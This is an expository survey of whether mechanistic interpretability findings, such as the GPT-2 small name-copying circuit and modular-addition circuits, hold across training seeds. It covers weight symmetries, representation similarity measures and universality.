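# How Much of a Circuit Finding Comes from the Random Seed and How Much from the Architecture

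## What a training seed changes, and what a claim about a circuit covers

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Researchers usually examine a single trained network. Training the same design again on the same data with different random choices produces a second network that performs about as well but may work differently inside. A finding about one network might therefore reflect its design, its data, or the random choices made during its training.

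Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, analysed GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 language models that OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 components that together find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the name that is left.

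This finding holds for at least one file of weights, the published GPT-2 small. It might also hold for every network trained the way OpenAI trained GPT-2 small, or for transformers in general, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The main experiments support only the claim about the one file. Wang and colleagues also took a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium. A small set of components directly influenced the answer there too, but some of them did not respond to the two names the way their counterparts in GPT-2 small did.

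They defend studying a single network by comparing it to a model organism in biology, where work on one species has taught biologists about many others. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a laboratory that works on fruit flies studies many individual flies, while the GPT-2 small file contains one trained network and is closer to a single fly than to a species.

### The parts of a network that researchers name

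A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers refer to a head by its layer and its number within that layer, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

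A circuit is a small set of connected components that carries out some task. To show that an attention head belongs to a circuit, researchers remove its output, replace it with an average, or swap in its output on a different sentence, then measure the effect on the network's answer. Wang and colleagues used averages taken over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. When they replaced the outputs of all components outside their circuit this way, the circuit kept 87% of the original gap between the network's scores for the two names. They also found combinations of heads whose removal affected the full network and the isolated circuit very differently, so the account is incomplete even for this one trained network.

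Heads are fairly coarse units, so for a finer view researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a few active features from a large dictionary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies sparse features to the same naming task in the same GPT-2 small, and gives the existing circuit work as one reason for the choice. That is sensible for any single study, but it means that many results come from one set of trained weights.

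### What a seed fixes, and what it leaves open

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. The generator is normally deterministic, so the same seed gives the same sequence every time. In training, this sequence determines the initial weights and how the training examples are shuffled and batched. If the training uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen activations at each step, the sequence also determines which ones.

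One training seed usually controls all of this, but *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes a project with separate seeds for the initial weights and the data order. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses "seed noise" only for noise from the initial weights and counts noise from data order separately. "We trained five seeds" can therefore mean different experiments in different papers.

Training runs with the same seed can still give different results, because computers store numbers to a limited precision, which makes the sum of a long list depend on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ returns 0, because rounding drops the 0.1, while doing the subtraction first returns 0.1. Graphics processors split long sums among many cores,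 and some operations add up the partial results in whatever order the cores finish. According to the post, the forward pass of a language model, which computes an output from an input, normally contains no such operation. A common implementation of attention does contain one in the backward pass, which computes how training should change the weights.

How much this matters in practice depends on the software. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* reports a 2024 experiment that trained 1,000 small graph networks on a single machine with nondeterministic operations. No two ended with the same weights. Deterministic operations avoid the problem but raised the training time from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds. Exact repetition is also possible for bigger systems, though it takes deliberate effort. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026)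 cites a record-and-replay method that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the official guidance for a widely used training library, does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, even with identical seeds.

Even such tiny differences grow early in training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both with otherwise identical randomness. Changing a single weight early enough reliably led the copies to different solutions, as shown by a rise in training error along the straight line between their final weights. The same change made later did not have this effect.

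Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested how much a shared seed matters in language models with a billion parameters. They took one released training run and repeated it twice from the same seed, with bit-identical starting weights and the same data order. Then they gave the original, the reruns and some runs from other seeds the same safety training, and compared which jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) worked on each. Copies that shared one pretraining run agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.985. Runs from different seeds correlated at 0.814 and runs from the same seed at 0.844, so sharing a seed added very little. The same-seed result comes from one seed and three runs, and it concerns behaviour rather than circuits. Still, it is a good reason for studies to count runs rather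 than seeds, and to treat two trainings from one seed as two runs.

### Four things called "the model"

People use "the model" to mean a run, an architecture, a training recipe or a family, often all within one paragraph. A run is one complete training of a network, which produces one set of weights. The architecture is the design of the network, meaning its type, depth, width and number of heads. The training recipe is everything fixed in training apart from the architecture and the seed, namely the data, optimiser, schedule and length. A family is a series of networks of different sizes built on a common plan, such as GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium.

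Claims about a run and claims about a recipe need different tests. "Head 9.6 copies names to the output" is a claim about a run, and interventions on that run can settle it. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the main name-copying heads in the same circuit at once, the score gap fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They guessed that dropout was the cause, since it trains a network to cope with missing parts. That guess is a claim about a recipe, so further work on GPT-2 small can't confirm it. Testing it requires training several networks with dropout and several without, then comparing how well their heads compensate.

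In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish the artifact, which is the particular network in an experiment, from the procedure that produced it: the architecture, training data, method of drawing initial weights and training objective. To let researchers study procedures, they trained BERT, a widely used language model from Google, 25 times, with different initial weights and a different shuffling of the data each time.

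Suppose L(s) is the score that a network trained with seed s would get on some measure. Sellam and colleagues summarise the training procedure by the average of L(s) over all possible seeds, which they estimate with the mean over their runs. The score from a single run is still an estimate of that average, but it can't show how much the score would change with another seed. Testing on more examples doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of L(s) for that one seed. Most researchers accept this limit because training many networks takes so much computing. Each of Sellam and colleagues' 25 runs took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

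Averaging over seeds works better for scores than for mechanisms. If half the runs solve a task one way and half another way, the average describes none of them. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Position*, a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. A researcher who averages over seeds treats the differences between them as noise that needs no explanation, usually without saying so, and Biderman and colleagues want such choices made openly. They observe that when someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 small, researchers typically do not know whether it exists in another seed, in another size, or earlier in training. If the neurons involved vary, a claim about neuron 347 in layer 8 is at the wrong level of detail, however well the experiments support it.

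Their remedy is to study the training process instead of finished models, because an account of the process applies to every network it produces. They would measure progress by whether researchers can predict a property before training ends, then correct a training run that is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the property they want. They grant that explaining one finished model is useful, for instance to a company that has to answer for a product, but they object to how much of the field does only that.

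### The universality hypothesis

Researchers have explicitly asked whether findings from a single network generalise since the start of this line of research. In *Zoom In*, the essay that set out the programme of studying circuits, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three speculative claims. One of them, the universality hypothesis, was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Their evidence came from image networks, where, for example, units that detect curves appeared in four different architectures. They called this evidence anecdotal and left open whether such low-level features were the rule or the exception.

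Olah and colleagues wrote that if the hypothesis holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for the same features in every network. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to pick a handful of socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. They would have to investigate each new network from scratch.

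Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality means that models share common principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Their experiments, on small networks trained to do algebra, favoured the weak form. They add that if universality fails, the field should shift from studying small models by hand towards automated methods that can directly interpret the models of interest.

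Strong universality should hold most easily between retrained copies of a network, since no two networks are trained in more similar ways. If the copies differ, the strong form is wrong as stated. The weak form is much harder to refute, because a sufficiently abstract description will nearly always fit two networks that do the same task. Evidence for weak universality is therefore strongest when the researcher fixes the level of description before looking at the second network.

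### Five ways in which two circuits can correspond

We still need to define "the same circuit." Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a paper reporting that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small language model keep track of noun phrases. There is no reason to expect the same two heads to do this job if the model were trained again. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the claim as written cannot transfer. Neuroscientists face a similar problem because no two brains are alike, so they compare cells on several properties, such as gene expression, wiring and firing pattern.

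Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five such properties for circuits. At a minimum, two circuits should correspond in function, meaning that they do the same job. For instance, knocking out either one might stop its network from outputting the right name. They correspond in position if they sit at the same depth, either absolutely (layer 3 in both) or relatively (halfway through both networks). They correspond in development if they form at the same point in training, such as after two billion tokens. They correspond in their relations if they connect to other parts of their networks in the same way. They correspond in configuration if they occupy the same region of weight space, where each point is one possible setting of the weights.

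Trott's best example is the induction head. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text, an induction head helps the network predict B when A appears again. Researchers have found these heads in networks of many sizes, and they form at similar times in training and at similar relative depths. They also depend on a second type of head, which attends to the preceding token, so they share a relation to another part of the network. This is weaker evidence than the other similarities because the pairing is part of the circuit's definition. Trott knew of nobody who had checked whether induction heads also share a configuration.

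A circuit can therefore recur in some of these respects and not in others. In his own measurements, heads that attend to the preceding token formed at consistent times but in much less consistent places.

### Does interpretability need to generalise at all?

Psychologists call research that describes individuals idiographic and research that looks for general laws nomothetic. Trott argues that interpretability researchers have mostly taken on the nomothetic task, with universal circuits as a stated goal, and that interpretability would be far more tractable if circuits were nearly universal. He concedes that generalisation doesn't matter for purely idiographic work, which aims only to describe individual models.

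This answer concerns the field's ambitions and does not apply to everyone. An auditor approving one deployed network can reasonably ignore every other network. But if the developer then trains a replacement, the auditor has no grounds for reusing any of the earlier work.

A related objection is that automated tools will soon map the circuits of any new network on demand, which would remove the need to extrapolate. Trott thinks a theory would still be useful, partly because the tools would produce many separate descriptions, which researchers would need a vocabulary to compare. He partly agrees with the objection that function alone settles whether two circuits are the same. Function is probably the only strictly necessary property, but agreement on the others makes a match more convincing, and disagreement can be informative when it corresponds to a known difference between the networks.

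He has a weaker answer to the complaint that most models come without retrained copies. He admits that the problem is even worse, because existing models reflect commercial and research interests and are not a representative sample of possible models. He points to the few open suites with repeated runs, such as Pythia, which has nine seeds at each of the four sizes he studied. He also defends his choice of a very simple type of head in closely matched networks, arguing that if generalisation cannot be established there, it is unlikely to be established elsewhere.

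### Training seeds and analysis seeds

Papers use "stability across seeds" to mean stability across either training seeds or analysis seeds. Changing the training seed produces another network, while changing the analysis seed affects only the random choices made when studying a finished network, such as which names go into the test sentences. Sparse autoencoders make the two especially easy to confuse because they are trained too. Biderman and colleagues note that two autoencoders starting from different random weights can learn different features from the same language model, but this difference comes from the autoencoders, since the language model is unchanged.

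Fine-tuning seeds fall in between. They change the weights, but the resulting networks share a pretraining run and can be very similar, as the correlation of 0.985 in Chang and colleagues' experiment shows. Agreement among these networks is weak evidence about what a new pretraining run would produce.

Stability across prompt samples and stability across retrained networks are both worth reporting, and neither can replace the other. If a circuit search returns the same heads for a hundred different samples of prompts, the search is stable on that network. The result would be the same even if no retrained copy of the network contained the circuit.

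## Theory: when two different sets of weights are the same network

Comparing weights number by number doesn't show whether two retrained copies of a network contain the same circuit, because two sets of weights can differ in every entry and still compute exactly the same function.

### Swapping two hidden units

Take a small network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and then applies ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero:

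h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  y = 3h₁ − h₂

For the input (1, 1) the hidden units give 1 and 2, so the output is 3 − 2 = 1. Now swap the two units and let each keep its outgoing weight:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂),  y = −h₁ + 3h₂

The hidden units now give 2 and 1, and the output is −2 + 3 = 1 again. All six weights have changed, but the two networks give the same output for every input because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

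Averaging the two sets of weights gives a third network that computes a different function. Both of its hidden units are ReLU(1.5x₁), its outgoing weights are both 1, and its output for (1, 1) is 3. So error can rise along the straight line between two sets of weights that are the same network. Kwok and colleagues measured this kind of rise, which on its own can't show that two networks work differently.

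A layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders. With ReLU, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. Attention heads can be reordered too, because a layer adds up their outputs. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the weights within a head act only through two matrix products. One determines where the head attends, and the other determines what it copies. Many different pairs of matrices have the same product, so researchers should compare the products.

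### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream allows even more freedom, because layers read it only through weights and write to it only by addition. If we apply the same rotation to the stream and to all the weights that read from it or write to it, nothing downstream changes. Suppose the stream holds (3, 4) and a unit reads it with weights (1, 2), giving 3 + 8 = 11. A quarter turn changes the stream to (−4, 3) and the weights to (−2, 1), and the unit still reads 8 + 3 = 11. A direction in one network's residual stream therefore can't be interpreted in another network until someone has worked out how the two sets of axes correspond.

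Normalisation limits this freedom somewhat. Transformers rescale the stream before each layer. One variant, RMSNorm, divides by a quantity that depends only on the vector's length, which rotation preserves. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which depends on the axes. Theus and colleagues move this subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which leaves an RMSNorm. Each coordinate's learned scale must move into the weights as well.

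Element-wise nonlinearities impose a stricter limit. ReLU acts on each hidden unit separately, so its result depends on the choice of axes. For example, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by a quarter turn to (1, 1), then apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1) instead. We can therefore swap hidden units within a layer but can't rotate them freely. The residual stream has no element-wise nonlinearity acting on it directly.

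Rotating a finished network leaves its function unchanged, but Adam, a common optimiser, limits which rotated versions training is likely to produce. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, so it treats some directions differently from others. Its first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount, whatever the size of the gradient. A gradient of (1, 0) therefore moves one weight. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71), so both weights move and the total step is 1.41 times as long.

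Theus and colleagues tested how much of the difference between retrained copies these symmetries explain. To align two networks, they searched for one rotation of the residual stream, a reordering of the hidden units in each layer, and a slightly looser matching of the heads. They then measured the barrier, which is how far the loss rises along the straight line between the two networks. After alignment, they found low or zero barriers between pairs of independently trained vision transformers and between pairs of independently trained GPT-2 models, where reordering alone had often left a barrier. This is good evidence that much of the apparent distance between copies is only a choice of coordinates. However, one of their methods chooses the alignment by minimising the loss directly, and a low barrier doesn't establish that each head performs the same function in both networks.

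### Four similarity measures

Most researchers compare activations rather than weights. They run both networks on the same n examples and record the activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each example and a column for each unit. They usually subtract each column's mean. In the formulas below, xᵢ is a column of X, s is a similarity measure such as correlation, and p is the number of units in the smaller layer.

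| Measure | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Best match (semi-matching) | (1/p) Σᵢ maxⱼ s(xᵢ, yⱼ) | Order of units; whether several units choose the same partner |
| One-to-one matching | max over pairings π of (1/p) Σᵢ s(xᵢ, y_π(i)) | Order of units |
| Canonical correlation (CCA) | (1/p) Σᵢ ρᵢ | Any invertible linear change, including rotation and unequal stretching |
| Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) | Rotation; scaling of all units by one factor |

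Best-match scoring pairs each unit with the most similar unit in the other network, even if that unit is already paired. Suppose the first network has two copies of one unit, and the second has that unit plus an unrelated one. The best-match score is 1 from the first network to the second and 0.5 from the second to the first. One-to-one matching gives 0.5 in both directions because it can use each unit only once.

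CCA finds the weighted sum of columns (units) in X and the weighted sum in Y that correlate most strongly, records their correlation ρ₁, then repeats the search for pairs orthogonal to those already found. CKA compares examples, measuring whether two inputs that are close together in one network are also close in the other. The double bars in its formula mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

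Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA for this purpose because they thought CCA ignores too many differences between representations. When a layer has at least as many units as there are examples, CCA generally returns a perfect score whatever the network has learned. They also argued that, with plain gradient descent and suitably random starting weights, stretching the activations more in some directions than others changes the distribution of training outcomes, while rotating them does not.

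Their test used ten copies of a ten-layer image network that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy and counted how often the two were at the same depth. Mean CCA succeeded 1.4% of the time and linear CKA 99.3%. On transformers, all the measures did reasonably well. The test shows that CKA can tell layers apart, but not that two layers contain the same features. Agreement between copies came mainly from the few directions with the most variance. In the last hidden layer, which had 64 units, the copies shared about ten directions, the same as the number of image classes.

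### How the measures disagree

Suppose a layer in network A has two units and we run four examples. The first unit gives (1, 1, −1, −1) and the second gives (1, −1, 1, −1). Network B has the same layer rotated by 45 degrees. Network C has it with the first unit multiplied by 10. In both cases the next layer can undo the change, so all three networks can have identical outputs. The scores, with correlation as the similarity for matching, are:

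| Comparison | Best match | One-to-one | CCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B (rotated) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| A with C (stretched) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

By matching, C is closer to A than B is. By CKA, B is closer, and by CCA they are equally close. The measures can disagree much more. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs pairs of representations related by an invertible linear map, which makes them identical under CCA, but their CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), or about 0.02 at M = 100.

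Similar conflicts occur in real networks. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, compared two retrained copies by looking for a group of neurons in each whose activations were weighted sums of the other group's, within a set tolerance. They found very little similarity in almost all convolutional layers, where CKA later found clear correspondences. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, observe that common measures often give conflicting results on whether networks that differ only in initialisation are similar at all. A claim that retrained copies learn similar representations therefore needs to specify the measure.

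CKA can change substantially even when the network's behaviour barely changes, as Davari, Horoi and colleagues showed in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022). In one demonstration, described in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), they started with two identical representations and moved a single example in one of them. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes remained as easy to separate as before. In another, they altered several layers so that CKA took values they had chosen in advance.

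The formula explains the first result because CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, and one far-away example creates a direction with very large variance. Even with 1,000 examples in network A's layer, spread evenly over the same four patterns, moving one of them far enough would lower CKA to about 0.001. Strong noise that is irrelevant to the task can also lower CKA between otherwise identical representations, and *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives how.

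Davari and colleagues built their examples deliberately, and ordinary retraining may rarely produce anything so extreme. Still, a low CKA between two copies is weak evidence that they work differently, and a researcher should at least check for outliers before reporting a low score.

### Scores that chance alone produces

Whatever the choice of s, the best match among many candidates scores high even when none of them is related to the target. Suppose we compare one unit with 1,000 unrelated candidates, measuring correlations over 100 independent examples. A typical candidate has a correlation near zero, give or take 0.1, but the best will reach about 0.32. With 12 candidates, the best would reach only about 0.16. An average best-match score of 0.3 could therefore be well above chance in a layer with 12 heads but no better than chance in a layer with 1,000 neurons.

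Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) report the same effect for attention heads in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They compare two heads by the cosine similarity of their attention patterns, averaged over prompts. For each head, they take the best match within the same layer of another run, then average over runs. Scores rose slightly when they let heads match across all layers, which they attribute simply to the larger pool of candidates.

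Attention patterns also have a higher baseline similarity than correlations do. Attention weights are never negative, and the first token can attend only to itself, so the patterns of any two heads have a positive cosine similarity. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token has little in common with one that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far, but their cosine similarity is 0.78 on a 3-token prompt, 0.68 on 5 tokens and 0.30 on 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts grow from 5 to 50 tokens, and some of that fall may come from the falling baseline rather than from the heads.

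To correct for this, researchers can compute the same maximum where no real match can exist. For neurons, they can shuffle the examples in one network so that its rows no longer correspond to the other's, then repeat the search many times. This works less well for attention, since a previous-token head behaves the same way on every prompt and would still match after the shuffle. Heads from untrained copies are a better control there. Kornblith and colleagues made a similar comparison using CKA and found much lower similarity with untrained networks. A maximum over layers also needs a control, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) warns that how researchers calibrate it can affect whether two measures seem to show different trends.

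### Do retrained copies differ only by a rotation?

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (May 2026) makes the strong claim that retrained transformers compute the same function and that their residual streams differ by what amounts to a random rotation. If this is right, features that a researcher finds in one run would carry over to any other run after a single matrix multiplication.

McCann tested this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), in which an encoder picks out features and a decoder rebuilds the activations from them. The score is explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The smaller test used a two-layer transformer with 104,000 parameters that checks whether brackets are properly nested. Five runs shared fixed input and output weights, and another five shared no weights. The larger test used nine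 runs of Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters.

An SAE from one Pythia run mostly failed on the others, with average scores between −2.11 and 0.75 depending on the layer. McCann then used orthogonal Procrustes to find the rotation R that minimised the squared differences between two runs' activations on the same text. With the rotation applied, the same SAE scored 0.85 to 0.99. On the bracket task, scores after rotation were at least 0.965 in both groups.

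The fitted rotations also looked random. The squared distance between a rotation matrix R in d dimensions and the identity matrix is 2d minus twice the sum of R's diagonal, and for a random rotation that sum is close to zero. In Pythia's 512 dimensions, the expected distance is therefore √1024 = 32, and McCann measured an average of 31.99.

These results are stronger evidence of a shared overall geometry than of shared features. On the bracket task, the SAE also scored 0.94 to 0.98 on pure noise with the same mean and covariance as the original activations. A high score therefore requires little more than matching the broad shape of the data, which a fitted rotation can do. A more direct test is whether each feature activates on the same tokens in both runs. On Pythia, the average correlation rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, and 15% to 51% of features exceeded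 0.5, depending on the layer, so the features partly agree but the runs are far from sharing a dictionary.

The paper's claim is hard to reconcile with how closely the SAE decoders matched before any rotation. Each decoder direction in one Pythia run had a close counterpart in another, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers. If the two streams differed by a random rotation, chance would give about 0.16 for an SAE with 4,096 features. McCann concludes that the decoders align while the encoders don't, but a decoder has to write in the coordinates of its own network. The SAEs may instead have started from the same random weights, with decoders that moved little during training. Retraining them with different analysis seeds would settle this.

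The evidence is weaker still for circuits. On the bracket task, McCann aligned pairs of runs using every symmetry the search covered, then used how much removing each component hurt one run to predict how much it would hurt the other. The correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, even though these runs had shared input and output weights, which should have made agreement easier. McCann also proposes rotating steering vectors, which are directions researchers add to the residual stream to change behaviour, before using them in another run. The experiments applied the vectors unrotated, so the reported failures fit the theory but don't test the proposed fix. The language model was also very small, with 70 million parameters.

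### One network, many valid circuits

Even a perfect alignment would leave a problem, because a single network can have many explanations that pass the usual tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

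They first searched for circuits by running each possible subnetwork on its own and keeping those that computed XOR without error, which left 85. For each circuit, they then looked for consistent ways to read its units as logic gates, and found 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in total. One reading might be "A or B, but not both", and another "A without B, or B without A". Both compute XOR, but through different intermediate steps.

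They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for places where the network might carry them out. To test each placement causally, they copied an intermediate value computed for one input into the computation for another, in both the algorithm and the network, and required the outputs to agree every time. Both algorithms passed, in 159 different placements.

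As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

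The raw totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, since two circuits can count as different when they differ by one connection. Choosing the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation in these experiments either. Méloux and colleagues accept that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. They also acknowledge that their networks are toys and that large language models may be different, but they think anyone who expects the problem to vanish with scale should show why.

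Uniqueness matters when comparing circuits across runs. Suppose a search finds circuit P in one copy and circuit Q in another. The copies may work differently, or both may contain both circuits and the search may have stopped at a different one in each. Repeated searches on a single language model sometimes stop at different circuits too. The researcher can distinguish these cases by aligning the two networks and testing Q in the first copy and P in the second.

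## Small networks that have been fully reverse-engineered

Small mathematical tasks make it easier to tell whether two retrained copies of a network really work differently, because researchers know the task's structure, can run every possible input, and can explain most of what a network with one hidden layer does. They can then train hundreds of copies and check the explanation in each.

### Adding numbers on a circle

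The most studied task is modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a 12-hour clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. The network receives two numbers a and b and must output the remainder of a + b after division by n, where n is usually 59 or 113. Each number is a separate symbol, so the network starts with no information about numerical order. It learns a list of values, called an embedding, for each symbol.

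Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe a method that Neel Nanda and colleagues had found in a small transformer, and call it the clock algorithm. The embedding places each number a on a circle at the angle 360° × k × a/n, where the whole number k is the circle's frequency. With n = 12 and k = 1, the number 10 is at 300° and the number 3 is at 90°. Their coordinates (cosine, then sine) are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The network adds the angles A and B by multiplying coordinates:

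cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, the angle for the number 1. The network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between the candidate's point and this one. The number 1, which is the right answer, gets a score of 1, and its neighbours 0 and 2 each get 0.87.

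That lead is narrow, and with n = 59 the closest wrong answer on any one circle scores 0.994. Networks therefore use several frequencies at once. In the 12-hour example, a second circle with k = 5 spaces neighbouring numbers 150° apart, so the answers 0 and 2 score −0.87 on it. Adding the scores from both circles gives the right answer a total of 2 and every wrong answer at most 1.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, worked out how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network has m frequencies picked at random. The right answer then beats all others by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

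m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With a lead of 10% of the top score and a probability of 90%, this gives 5 frequencies for n = 59 and 7 for n = 590. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

### Which frequencies a run learns

Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven tasks of this general kind, including addition mod 113 and mod 118, using four seeds for each architecture on each task. The networks used the same method in every run, but which frequencies they used, and how many, varied with the seed.

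For a prime n, if the architecture treats the numbers as unrelated symbols, the choice of frequencies has to come from the seed. Relabelling every number a as 5a leaves the task the same, because 5a + 5b = 5(a + b), but turns each frequency into a different one. Random starting weights and a random choice of training examples are equally likely under either labelling, so all frequencies must be equally common over many seeds.

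When n is not prime, this symmetry is incomplete, and networks can favour some frequencies over others. At n = 66, McCracken and colleagues found that every architecture they tried favoured frequencies that share a factor with 66. Architecture also strongly affects how many frequencies a network learns. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use about n/2 frequencies, or 29 for n = 59. Adding either an embedding or a second layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

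### Permutations, representations and cosets

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another is S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues proposed a single algorithm for all groups, based on representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and each frequency is one representation. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for the inputs a and b, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores each candidate answer by how well its matrix matches the product.

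Every group has a fixed list of basic representations, and S5 has six that a network could use. Across 50 seeds, most networks trained on S5 learned two of them. These were usually the "sign" representation, which records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and a four-dimensional one called "standard". Others appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. The list is something like the periodic table that Olah and colleagues hoped for, but it doesn't predict which representations a given run will learn.

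Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated this setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the groups of rearrangements of five and six objects. Almost every neuron followed cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. For example, all the rearrangements that put a particular object in a particular place form one coset.

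In a typical example, a neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the first rearrangement and another of these values from the second. The two values sum to zero exactly when the combined rearrangement puts, say, object 1 in place 5, so a nonzero sum means that object 1 is not in place 5. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so a second neuron with reversed signs is needed to detect them. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify any element of S5.

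Stander and colleagues then intervened on the S5 networks. Reversing the sign of both inputs to the hidden layer left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to 0%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which also responds to negative sums, lowered the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Only the coset account predicts this improvement. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the trivial case of the sign representation. They also showed that counting shared cosets would produce the output pattern that Chughtai and colleagues had taken as evidence of matrix multiplication.

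An intervention supports Chughtai and colleagues' account. When they replaced hidden activations with exact entries of the product matrix, the loss fell by 70%. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later proposed a third description, the ρ-set circuit. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) credits this description with reconciling the other two.

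The choice of account affects how many circuits we count. Stander and colleagues found that neurons for one subgroup of ten rearrangements concentrated on different representations in different runs. These are different circuits under the matrix account but the same circuit under the coset account.

Before training, Jeong and colleagues used the multiplication table of S5 alone to calculate which small subspace of the embedding a successful network should end up using. The calculation left two candidates, each corresponding to a four-dimensional representation. No relabelling of S5 turns one into the other, so they need not be equally common, and all 20 seeds favoured the same one. The seed mainly affected the timing, with test accuracy reaching 95% after anywhere from 27,600 to 160,500 steps.

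The starting weights can still overturn this preference. By chance, about 13% of the initial embedding (by squared size) lies in each candidate subspace. Raising the losing candidate's share to 15% made it win in three of ten runs, and 18% made it win in all ten. Jeong and colleagues don't know why the other candidate wins by default.

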